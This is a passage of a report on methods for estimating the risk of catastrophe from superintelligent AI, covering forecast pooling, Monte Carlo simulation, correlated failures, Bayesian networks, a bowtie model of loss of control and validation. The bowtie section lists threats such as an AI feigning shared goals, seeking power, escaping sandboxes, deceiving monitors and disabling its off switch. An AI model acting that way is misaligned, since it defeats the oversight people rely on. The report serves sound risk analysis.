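Multiplying the two groups' odds gives a lower probability of catastrophe than either group's forecast, because the rule assumes a starting probability of 50% and treats both forecasts as evidence against catastrophe. If both groups had started from 1% instead, the rule adjusted for that starting point would give 2.9%. Multiplying the odds is a poor choice here in any case, because it assumes the groups have independent evidence, and they spent two months sharing theirs.

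Linear and logarithmic pooling also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If each group updates by Bayes' rule, their forecasts become 71% and 1.2%, and the linear pool is 36%. But if the analyst pools first and then updates the pooled 10%, the answer is 53%. With logarithmic pooling, the answer is 15% in either order. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this property external Bayesianality.

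Logarithmic pooling has a different fault, which matters in a model with many branches. Pooling each branch separately can change a total that the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. One assigns 18% to a catastrophe after a sudden takeoff and 2% to one after a gradual takeoff, while the other reverses the two figures. Logarithmic pooling gives 6.3% for each branch, so the total falls to about 12.5%. Linear pooling gives 10% for each branch and keeps the total at 20%.

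*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula avoids both faults. It also reports that some statisticians reply that a pooled figure isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. That is reasonable, but analysts still have to choose whether to pool before or after they update, and keep to that choice. Otherwise they could change the result by switching the order.

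Very low forecasts have much more influence on a logarithmic pool than on a linear one. At the start of the collaboration, one sceptic put the risk at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Pooling that with 20% gives 10% under the linear rule, almost the same as before, but 0.0016% under the logarithmic one. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), this sensitivity to low probabilities may be why logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real-world data. An expert who says "one in a billion" may know something important, but it would be unwise to let one person's choice among tiny probabilities determine a government's estimate.

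### When to report separate results

Pooling works well when experts broadly agree on how to understand the problem and differ only in detail. If three security engineers put P3 at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6, both linear and logarithmic pooling give 0.52, and using that figure loses little information. The engineers' performance on test questions could justify giving their estimates unequal weights.

If four people who train AI models put P4 at 0.2, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.85, the average is 0.53, which is far from what any of them thinks. The analysts should first check that everyone answered the same question, then ask what divides the two pairs. Perhaps the optimists assume that findings about current AI will hold for an ASI and the pessimists don't. If so, the analysts already have a parameter for this, *transfer*, and should ask everyone for P4 assuming transfer and assuming no transfer. If the answers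 still fall into two clusters, the analysts should run the model once for each cluster.

It is also better to report results separately when the weights are arbitrary. A 50:50 pool of the concerned and sceptical forecasters would reflect the decision to recruit 11 of each. If the institute had invited 20 sceptics and two concerned specialists, the average forecast would have been much lower, even though the evidence was the same.

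A pooled figure can hide differences that affect what the minister should do. Experts may prefer opposite precautions, as Bostrom and Goertzel do on how strictly to isolate an AI. They may also disagree less than their probabilities suggest. Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the concerned and sceptical groups could in principle have the same Belief in catastrophe, meaning that they view the evidence for it the same way. They would then differ only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

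Sometimes separate results lead to the same decision, so there is no need to pool them. Baum and colleagues observe that even Goertzel's 10% estimate could justify extensive regulation. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

When the results do lead to different decisions, the analysts can calculate how much trust in each group would change the minister's choice. Suppose her limit is 1%, and either the concerned group's forecast of 20% or the other group's forecast of 0.12% is right. The linear pool reaches 1% when the concerned group's weight is (1 − 0.12) ÷ (20 − 0.12), or about 4.4%. The minister then only has to decide whether the concerned group has more than about a one in 23 chance of being right. The analysts should show her both forecasts alongside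 this figure, because if they gave her only a pooled number, they would be making that judgement for her.

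## Calculating the result and showing how uncertain it is

The minister's analysts can multiply the six ASI-PATH probabilities in a few seconds, but working out how far to trust the result takes longer. They have a range for each probability instead of an exact value, and several of the ranges may be wrong for the same reason.

### Monte Carlo simulation

*Monte Carlo simulation* is the usual way to calculate a result from factors given as ranges. A computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, records the answer and starts again. After several thousand rounds, analysts can report the average, the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of the answers. Touzet and colleagues consider the method well suited to attack chains and accident sequences, but warn that poor ranges will produce poor results.

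Using ranges instead of single values can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability known only to lie between 0.01 and 1. The computer spreads its draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it picks a value between 0.01 and 0.1 as often as one between 0.1 and 1. The median for each condition is then 0.1, and the product of the three medians is 0.001. But the average of the products is about 0.01, ten times as high, because about one draw in six gives a product above 0.01, and those draws account for 86% of the average.

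If the minister wants a single probability, she should use the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero faces an overall risk of 5%, and the same reasoning applies to a longer list of possibilities. The median is instead the value that the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. The minister should also see the range covering the middle 90% of answers, which in the worked example runs from 0.002% to 4.6%.

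How the draws are spread across each range matters as much as the range's endpoints. If the computer spread its draws evenly on an ordinary scale instead of a logarithmic one, it would pick a value above 0.1 about nine times in ten, and the average product would be 0.13 instead of 0.01. Experts who say "between 0.01 and 1" haven't said which spread they mean, so the analysts need to ask them.

Taking more draws reduces the sampling error in the calculated average but doesn't correct errors in the experts' ranges. With 1,000 draws on the logarithmic scale, the average would typically be off by about 10%, and with 10,000 draws by about 3%.

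### Steps that fail together

The three conditions above were independent, which is rarely true of the steps towards an AI catastrophe. Suppose that giving an AI safe goals, often called *alignment*, is either hard or easy, with even odds. Developers train the AI, test its goals and correct any faults they find. If alignment is hard, each of these three steps fails with probability 0.9, and if it is easy, each fails with probability 0.1. On average each step fails half the time, so an analyst who treats them as independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The correct figure is

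(0.5 × 0.9³) + (0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.365

which is almost three times as high.

A chain of conditional probabilities like the one in ASI-PATH would also give 0.365, provided the experts raised the chance of failure at each step enough to account for earlier failures. Once training has failed, alignment is 90% likely to be hard, so the chance that testing fails rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Once training and testing have both failed, the chance that correction fails is 0.89. Few people would make such large adjustments in their heads. It is easier to ask experts how likely alignment is to be hard, and then how likely each step is to fail if it is hard and if it is not.

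Dependence can also lower a risk. For example, the date of the first seed AI moves P3 and P4 in opposite directions. If containment fails with probability 0.1 for an early AI and 0.9 for a late one, while attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.9 for an early AI and 0.1 for a late one, the chance that both fail is 0.09. Multiplying the averages would give 0.25. A shared cause of failure also lowers the result of an OR gate. The chance that at least one of the three alignment steps fails is 0.875 if they are independent and 0.635 if they share a cause.

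The values drawn in a simulation can also depend on each other, because experts who are too optimistic about one condition are probably too optimistic about the next. If the three values in the Monte Carlo example always moved together, the median product would still be 0.001, but the average would rise from 0.01 to 0.07. Analysts can link the draws with a *copula*, a function that controls how closely the values move together without changing their individual ranges. Touzet and colleagues note that choosing the right copula can be difficult.

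### Pilditch's network of common causes

A Bayesian network gives a shared cause its own node, as with hacking skill in the sandbox example. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* (TD_Pilditch, 2022) used one to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from a misaligned AGI. The network has 11 yes-or-no variables, five of which have no causes within the model.

| Starting condition | Probability by 2070 | What it affects |
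|---|---|---|
| Building an AGI is feasible and affordable | 65% | Whether anyone builds one |
| A workable AGI design exists | 65% | The AI's goals, its ability to evade control, its power, and whether anyone builds it |
| The surrounding systems give an AI the means to cause a catastrophe | 20% | Its power |
| Users don't understand the system they put the AI into | 40% | Its goals and its ability to evade control |
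| Users can't see the AI's dangerous features | 50% | Their incentive to build and deploy it |

If the design is workable, the AI has a 60% chance of having misaligned goals when its users understand the surrounding system and an 80% chance when they don't. The same probabilities apply to evading control. A catastrophe can happen only if someone has built an AGI that has misaligned goals, can evade control and has enough power. If people also have an incentive to deploy it, the probability of catastrophe is 95%. Without that incentive, it is 10%, to allow for accidents and reckless users.

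The structure matters because four of the requirements for a catastrophe depend on the design node. An analyst who forecast each requirement separately and multiplied the results would count the node's 65% four times, and that mistake alone would make the risk estimate too low by a factor of 3.6.

TD_Pilditch also corrects an error in the other direction, at the incentive node. It starts from Carlsmith's 80% for the incentive to build such systems, but cuts this to 1% when users can see that the AI has misaligned goals and can evade control. Averaged over users who can and can't see the danger, the incentive to deploy the most dangerous kind of AI is about 40%. Using 80% throughout would nearly double the estimated risk.

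TD_Pilditch then ran the network 10,000 times for each year, drawing the inputs from ranges. The November 2022 version of *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* put the risk at 1.68% by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and at 6.53% by 2100. The estimate for 2070 rises to 5.32% if someone has built an AGI by then.

These forecasts are old, and a 2023 revision left out the question of when AGI would arrive because the release of the GPT models had cast doubt on the earlier estimates. But a network is easy to update. With the central inputs it gives about 1.6% for 2070, and raising both feasibility and design to 100% increases this to about 3.7%. The 20% for surrounding systems is a bigger worry, because the result is directly proportional to it and TD_Pilditch describes it as a placeholder that needs research.

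Each extra arrow into a yes-or-no variable doubles the number of probabilities in its table, from 8 with three causes to 16 with four and 32 with five. TD_Pilditch's catastrophe node has five causes, but 30 of its 32 entries must logically be zero, since an AGI that nobody has built can't cause a catastrophe. The incentive node has four causes, and all 16 of its entries are judgements because logic doesn't fix any of them.

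Jackson and colleagues note that a model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and a model with 10 parameters has 45. Most modellers assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". They also warn that the numbers describing a link may be so uncertain that adding it defeats the purpose. Adding a common cause is usually the remedy that requires the fewest numbers. Describing six yes-or-no conditions without assuming anything about how they are related takes 63 probabilities. If one yes-or-no cause explains all the dependence between them, 13 are enough, one for the cause and two for each condition.

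The minister's analysts already have a common cause in *transfer*, the probability that findings about current AI hold for an ASI. Their invented numbers give a 34% probability that containment and the attempts at safe goals both fail. If the other factors in the model multiply to 0.12, the overall risk is 4.1%. This is a weighted average of 0.24% if the findings transfer and 5.8% if they don't. If the minister's limit is 1%, she needs to see both figures, because only the first is below it.

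### A bowtie model of loss of control

A *bowtie* diagram has a single event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left, and an event tree of its consequences on the right. A model published in June 2026 uses one to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It starts with six threats, each of which must get past two or three barriers.

| Threat | Chance that it arises | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Chance that it gets through |
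|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Sandboxing 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Safety testing and audits 50%, international governance 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| AI pretends to share human goals | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
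| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | Oversight rules 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off switch | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%, spare off switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
| People misuse an aligned AI | 10% | Access controls 45%, international governance 55% | 2.5% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the figures before it, and the six add up to about 12%. To include uncertainty, the modellers gave every input a *triangular* range, with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For sandboxing these were 50%, 60% and 70%, and the computer picked values near 60% most often. After 1,000 rounds, the median chance of losing control was 12.8%, and the middle 90% of results lay between 11.3% and 14.4%.

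That range is far too narrow for a forecast that reaches to 2070. It is narrow mostly because the model draws every input separately, so when one draw is too high, another is usually too low, and the errors cancel. The modellers take the narrow range as a sign of robustness, but experts who misjudge how hard AI is to control would probably misjudge most of the barriers in the same direction. Setting all the inputs on the left side of the diagram to the bottom of their ranges gives a result of 4.3%, and setting them all to the top gives 30%.

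The assumption that barriers fail independently affects the central figure even more. An AI clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be clever enough to deceive its monitors. In the extreme case, whenever the strongest barrier on a path fails, all the others fail too, and the total rises to 38%. The modellers acknowledge that correlated failures could make the true risk higher.

They also assume that no two threats arise together, which lets them add the probabilities of the six paths. This raises the result. If the threats were independent, the total would fall only slightly, to 11.8%. But one badly designed AI might well seek power, deceive its makers and disable its off switch at once. If the six paths overlapped completely, the chance of losing control would be that of the most likely path, 2.7%. The same inputs can therefore give anything from 2.7% to 38%, depending on how the parts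 are related.

The inputs are also weakly supported. The modellers took them from published work, but they acknowledge in their notes that no source directly gives the figure for many of them. The 60% failure rate for sandboxing, for example, rests largely on an online discussion of games in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. Several inputs also draw on overall estimates of AI risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI. The modellers observe that their 12.8% result agrees with expert estimates, including Ord's, but this is weak confirmation because his figure helped to set the inputs.

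One of the six threats, people using an aligned AI as a weapon, doesn't belong in the model because those people haven't lost control of the AI. It still accounts for about a fifth of the total.

The right side of the diagram contains a more serious mistake. For each of six consequences, the modellers multiply the chance of losing control by the chance that the remaining safeguards fail, and then by a severity score out of 10. The sum, 1.85, already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, but they describe it as the expected severity *if* humans lose control, and conclude that safeguards would prevent most of the harm. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives about 14, which is above the ten-point maximum because the formula adds consequences that can happen together. The safeguards are also doubtful, since they include worldwide emergency shutdown, which would probably not be available if people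 could no longer stop the AI.

The modellers deserve credit for publishing every input, because nobody could make these checks otherwise. Their figures can also be used to calculate the overall chance of extinction or disempowerment, which is more useful than the severity score. The probability that all the safeguards against that outcome fail is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 23%, so its overall chance is 2.9%.

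### Belief and Plausibility

A probability of 0.6 may rest on hundreds of tests or on almost no evidence. Lohn, a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that analysts report two more figures to distinguish these cases. *Belief* is the weight of the evidence for a claim. *Plausibility* is one minus the weight of the evidence against the claim.

Lohn illustrates the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides definitely don't. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists because you haven't seen the other three sides, and it would disappear if you looked at them.

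An expert can give the same information as a triplet [C, N, I], which stands for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and for the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C ÷ (C + N).

Suppose the minister's experts put both P3 (containment fails) and P5 (the AI doesn't make its own goals safe) at 0.6. They have many sandbox tests for P3, and their triplet is [0.54, 0.36, 0.10]. They have only theory for P5, and the triplet is [0.06, 0.04, 0.90]. Belief and Plausibility are therefore 0.54 and 0.64 for P3, but 0.06 and 0.96 for P5. If a table listed only 0.6 for each, readers couldn't see how much more there is to learn about P5.

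The mathematics of Dempster-Shafer theory is well established. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) traces it to work by Dempster in 1967 and Shafer in 1976. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) cites applications to ship collisions, natural disasters, and oil and gas plants.

### Combining two experts

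In Lohn's main example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. They could be pure ignorance, which gives the triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80], or confidence that no catastrophe will happen, which gives [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

If the remainder is certainty, the experts partly contradict each other. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

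- Both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- In conflict: (0.15 × 0.80) + (0.85 × 0.20) = 0.29

*Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Here Dempster's rule is the same as multiplying the experts' odds, which is why the result is lower than either expert's figure.

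Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance. The triplets are then [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
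| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

The experts gave the same two numbers in every row, yet Belief varies by a factor of ten and Plausibility ranges from 4% to 100%. Most of this variation comes from the analyst's guess about what the experts meant by the remainder. To replace that guess, Lohn proposes that policymakers ask experts for the probability of the catastrophe, how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two extra questions take little effort and would be worth asking even if nobody applied either rule.

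### Limits, and the Bayesian reply

Lohn concedes that having several rules that give different results is an important shortcoming. Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume that each expert brings separate evidence. If ten experts each give the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], their combined Belief is 80%, even if all ten have read the same articles. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would leave Belief at 15% in this example.

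Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when experts conflict. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to a sudden takeover and 1% to a gradual one, while another assigns 99% to no takeover and 1% to a gradual one. The gradual takeover is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both consider it very unlikely. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) warns that paradoxes in Dempster-Shafer theory can lead to overconfident and mistaken conclusions where errors could be catastrophic. In this example, Yager's rule would assign nearly all the belief to ignorance, which describes the situation much better.

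An experiment with image recognition also favours Yager's rule for showing conflict. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) compared the gap between Belief and Plausibility with how much people disagreed about what the images showed. From the least to the most disputed images, the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.043 under Yager's rule, but only from 0.002 to 0.005 under Dempster's. Dempster's rule ranked the images almost as well, but the differences in the gap were too small to notice.

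The gap between Belief and Plausibility also widens quickly when conditions are chained together. If three independent conditions each have a Belief of 0.3 and a Plausibility of 0.9, the Belief that all three hold is 0.03 and the Plausibility is 0.73. With six conditions, the minister would probably learn only that the catastrophe is neither certain nor impossible.

Bayesians reply that probability can represent ignorance perfectly well, as long as analysts report a whole distribution. Take the die again. Someone who started out thinking that any number of stars from none to six was equally likely, and then saw one star on three sides, should conclude the following:

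| Stars on the whole die | Chance of rolling a star | Probability that this is the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 29% |
| 2 | 2/6 | 34% |
| 3 | 3/6 | 26% |
| 4 | 4/6 | 11% |

The two ends of the table are Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, but the table also shows how likely each value is. Its average gives anyone who has to place a bet a single probability of 37%. TD_Pilditch similarly notes that the answers of 100 experts could average 50% whether they range from 48% to 52% or from 20% to 80%, but the wider spread should make us less confident in the average. Touzet and colleagues add that Bayesian probabilities are degrees of belief that analysts can update as evidence arrives, which suits events too rare to count.

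The weak point of this reply is its starting assumption that every number of stars was equally likely, which nothing about the die shows. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify. The Monte Carlo example supports his objection, since changing the shape of three ranges raised the average from 1% to 13%.

On balance, the Bayesian method of calculation is better, because the minister has to compare the risk with a limit and an interval from 0.03 to 0.73 won't help her do that. But Lohn's questions are better, so the minister's analysts should collect a triplet for every parameter and print it beside the probability. Lohn notes that even the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of Belief and Plausibility, agrees that these measures fit the way people naturally summarise evidence.

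### Using several models side by side

The methods so far deal with doubt about the numbers. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the diagram has the right events and relations, and ranges around the parameters can't show it. The bowtie simulation could not have produced 38%, because it varied the barriers' failure rates but always assumed that the barriers fail independently.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Weather forecasters average several models, weighting each by how well it has predicted the weather so far. Their combined forecasts are well calibrated and have narrower ranges than the raw collection of models. Nobody can calculate such weights for models of ASI catastrophe because there are no outcomes to score them against. Any weights would be opinions about which model's diagram is more realistic.

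Comparing models is useful even without weighting them. Jackson and colleagues argue that people can have more confidence in results that are similar across models with different assumptions, and that any differences show which assumption matters most. Two models might also give different estimates of a risk but rank the same precaution first.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share inputs. For 2070, Carlsmith's original estimate of an existential catastrophe was 5%, TD_Pilditch's network gives 1.7%, and the bowtie gives 2.9% for extinction or disempowerment. The three models have different structures and agree to within a factor of three, but TD_Pilditch took several inputs from Carlsmith, and the bowtie's notes cite him for many of its own. If he was wrong about how hard alignment is, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

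Touzet and colleagues describe a ladder of ways to present uncertainty, taken from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At the bottom, analysts only name the hazard. Higher up, they give a worst case, then a plausible upper bound, then a best estimate. Next, they draw a curve showing the chance that the damage will exceed each possible level. At the top, they draw a family of such curves, whose spread shows how far the experts or other sources disagree. Using a family of curves separates randomness from ignorance, which a single curve mixes together.

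The minister's specification covers one level of damage, so her analysts can use a small table instead of the curves. Their invented numbers are for a single seed AI, but five developers might each build one. Suppose that, once we know whether the findings transfer, each AI's escape and goals are independent of the others', and that the remaining factors still multiply to 0.12.

| | One seed AI | Five seed AIs |
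|---|---|---|
| Findings transfer (30% likely) | 0.24% | 1.2% |
| Findings don't transfer (70% likely) | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| Weighted average | 4.1% | 8.4% |

An average of all the cases would be about 6%, but the separate figures are more informative. The top row shows that if a developer's safety results carry over to an ASI, the risk is below the minister's 1% limit with one seed AI but not with five. A developer therefore can't establish that the risk is below the limit by showing only that its own results carry over.

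## Testing a model whose outcome has never happened

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against decades of flood records, but the minister's analysts have no such records for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it with outcomes, yet these models exist to help people avoid those outcomes.

The analysts would also learn very little by waiting. Under their invented numbers, the risk is 0.24% if findings about current AI hold for an ASI, and 5.8% if they don't. The probability that 2050 passes without a catastrophe is therefore 99.8% in the first case and 94.2% in the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If that happened, the analysts would raise their probability that the findings hold from 30% to 31%. Other tests are available now, and they can show that a model is bad but can't prove that it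 is right.

### Sensitivity analysis

In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change an input and see how far the result moves. ASI-PATH multiplies six factors, so halving any one of them halves the risk. The factor with the widest range therefore matters most. The table starts from a central estimate of 4.1% and shows the result of moving one factor at a time to each end of its range, using invented ranges.

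| Factor | Central value | Range | Resulting risk | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: self-improvement can produce an ASI | 0.8 | 0.6–0.96 | 3.1–4.9% | 1.6 |
| P2: someone builds a seed AI | 0.5 | 0.25–0.75 | 2.0–6.1% | 3 |
| P3: containment fails | 0.62 | 0.4–0.8 | 2.6–5.3% | 2 |
| P4: human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.55 | 0.2–0.8 | 1.5–6.0% | 4 |
| P5: the AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 0.6 | 0.06–0.96 | 0.4–6.5% | 16 |
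| P6: nothing deters the ASI | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 | 2.5–7.4% | 3 |

Width here means the ratio between a range's top and bottom values. P4 and P6 both span 0.6, but P4 has more effect because its top value is four times its bottom one. Only P5 could bring the risk below the minister's 1% limit by itself, and it would have to be under about 0.15.

Varying one factor at a time can miss important combinations. If P2 and P4 are both at the bottom of their ranges, the risk is 0.7%, though neither alone brings it below 1%. The table also leaves out *transfer*, which affects P3 and P4 together. The risk is 24 times higher if the findings don't transfer than if they do, a bigger difference than any of the six factors makes. Analysts should therefore vary the shared causes in a model as well as the factors they influence.

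The halving rule applies only to products. In the sandbox example with an OR gate, the two safeguards failed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the chance of at least one failure was 0.28. Halving the larger probability cuts this to 0.19, while halving the smaller one cuts it to 0.24.

Jackson and colleagues point out that errors in a parameter matter less if large changes in it hardly affect the result. They also warn that where data are scarce, the conclusions may shift a great deal as parameters vary within their plausible ranges. If they do, the analysts should tell the minister so instead of looking for a version of the model with steadier results.

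### Shapley values

The minister may also ask how much of the risk comes from each factor. This has no obvious answer when the factors are multiplied together, because the effect of one depends on the values of the others. *Shapley values*, from game theory, deal with this by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change.

Suppose the analysts want to explain why the outlook is worse if findings don't transfer. If findings transfer, containment fails with probability 0.2 and attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.1, so both fail with probability 0.02. If findings don't transfer, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so both fail with probability 0.48. The analysts have to divide the difference of 0.46 between containment and goals.

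| Order of change | Increase due to containment | Increase due to goals |
|---|---|---|
| Containment first | 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 | 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40 |
| Goals first | 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36 | 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Goals therefore account for slightly more of the increase. With six factors there are 720 possible orders, which a computer can work through instantly.

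Comparing two realistic situations is more informative than dividing up the whole risk from a starting point of zero for every factor. Starting from zero would give each of ASI-PATH's six conditions exactly one sixth of the risk, whatever its probability. A catastrophe happens in the model only if all six conditions hold, so the whole risk is attributed to whichever factor changes last, and each factor is last equally often.

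Jackson and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to test a model's quality. If the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the inputs, the model is at least internally coherent. The example above would fail this test if a second panel agreed with the first except in giving 0.1 for containment and 0.2 for goals when findings transfer. The total increase would still be 0.46, but containment would account for 0.28 of it and goals for 0.18. The analysts shouldn't tell the minister which is the bigger problem until they know why the panels differ. Even a stable order wouldn't show that the model matches reality, since every panel could be using the same wrong diagram.

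### Checking parts of the model against data

Analysts can test some parts of a model even when they can't test the whole. Jackson and colleagues propose randomised trials, such as ones where novice hackers attempt a challenge with unrestricted access to an AI. Modellers should compare a trial's result with their estimate before adding the result to the model. Otherwise the same result would both set the estimate and appear to confirm it.

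The minister's security engineers could predict how often the developer's current AI will escape from the proposed containment system. Suppose they predict 10%, and the AI then escapes in 8 of 20 independent attempts. If their prediction were right, 8 or more escapes would happen in only about one in 2,400 such sets of 20 attempts, so the analysts would have to revise P3. A good result would support only the part of P3 that assumes findings transfer.

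Modellers can also check an input by working out what else would have to be true if it were correct. Tadepalli applies this check to informal polls at Anthropic, in which staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, which he translates into a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That probably underestimates AI's whole effect, because the question compared OpenAI's latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. But the gap between 7 and 1.3 is a good reason to adjust the Anthropic poll results before using them in a model.

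### Scoring forecasts of earlier steps

Some steps toward a catastrophe would happen years before it, so forecasters can score their predictions of those steps. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI progress up to superintelligence in enough detail to grade. Two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes that took a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate to about 75%.

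The grade depends on the scoring method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% from the start. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. Anyone who wants to be graded later should keep an exact copy of the forecast and state the scoring rule in advance.

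Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that a forecast she had made in January was much too conservative. The forecast was about AI's *time horizon*, meaning how long a software task would take a human expert if AI can complete it about half the time. She had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March the estimated horizon had already risen from about 5 hours to 12. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the test she was using to score her forecast was close to the limit of what it could measure.

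Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as the advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

These scores are most useful for P2, because they show that the minister's panel may be too slow to expect a seed AI. They are much less informative about P4 to P6.

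### A second team and a register of assumptions

Errors in a diagram are hard for its makers to see. The minister could give her specification to a second team and ask it to build its own model without seeing the first one. If the results differ, the teams can swap one part at a time between the models to find which part causes the difference. Jackson and colleagues recommend that the organisation checking a model should not also provide services to its developer. They also caution that results from differently structured models can be hard to compare. Comparison is easier if the teams agree beforehand on which outcome to estimate, along with a few intermediate quantities, such as the probability that someone builds a seed AI by 2035.

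Outside readers can find mistakes in a model if its creators publish their work. In 2025, an outside critic examined the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model's creators agreed to fix several errors and paid a $500 bounty, but maintained that their main conclusion stood. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic in the same way, because Anthropic redacted evidence behind it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well have reached a different figure.

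The analysts should also keep a register of assumptions, with the observation that would overturn each one. Part of theirs might look like this:

| Assumption | Affects | Observation that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of safety findings hold from one AI generation to the next | Transfer, P3, P4 | Fewer than half of this year's findings hold for the next generation |
| Tests bring out an AI's full abilities | Every figure based on a capability score | An AI does something in ordinary use that it failed to do in tests |
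| At most five developers could build a seed AI | P2, P3 | A sixth developer's AI designs and trains a successor |
| The minister can see all large projects at home | P2 | Inspectors find an undeclared one |
| An ASI would not make its own goals safe, with probability 0.6 | P5 | None available before an ASI exists |

The factor in the last row has the widest range, and it depends on an assumption that no early observation could clearly disprove. The minister therefore shouldn't expect that range to narrow much.

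Jackson and colleagues found general agreement that modellers should update their models when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. A much more capable AI, a new test result or a failed assumption would each be a reason to update. If the minister's model had been reviewed only once a year, it would not have reflected most of what happened in 2026.

### How one model changed during 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a good example of a forecast whose revisions are on record. It forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. It doesn't estimate the risk of catastrophe. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than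 the previous model did. During 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Newer AI models and a faster trend in time horizons |
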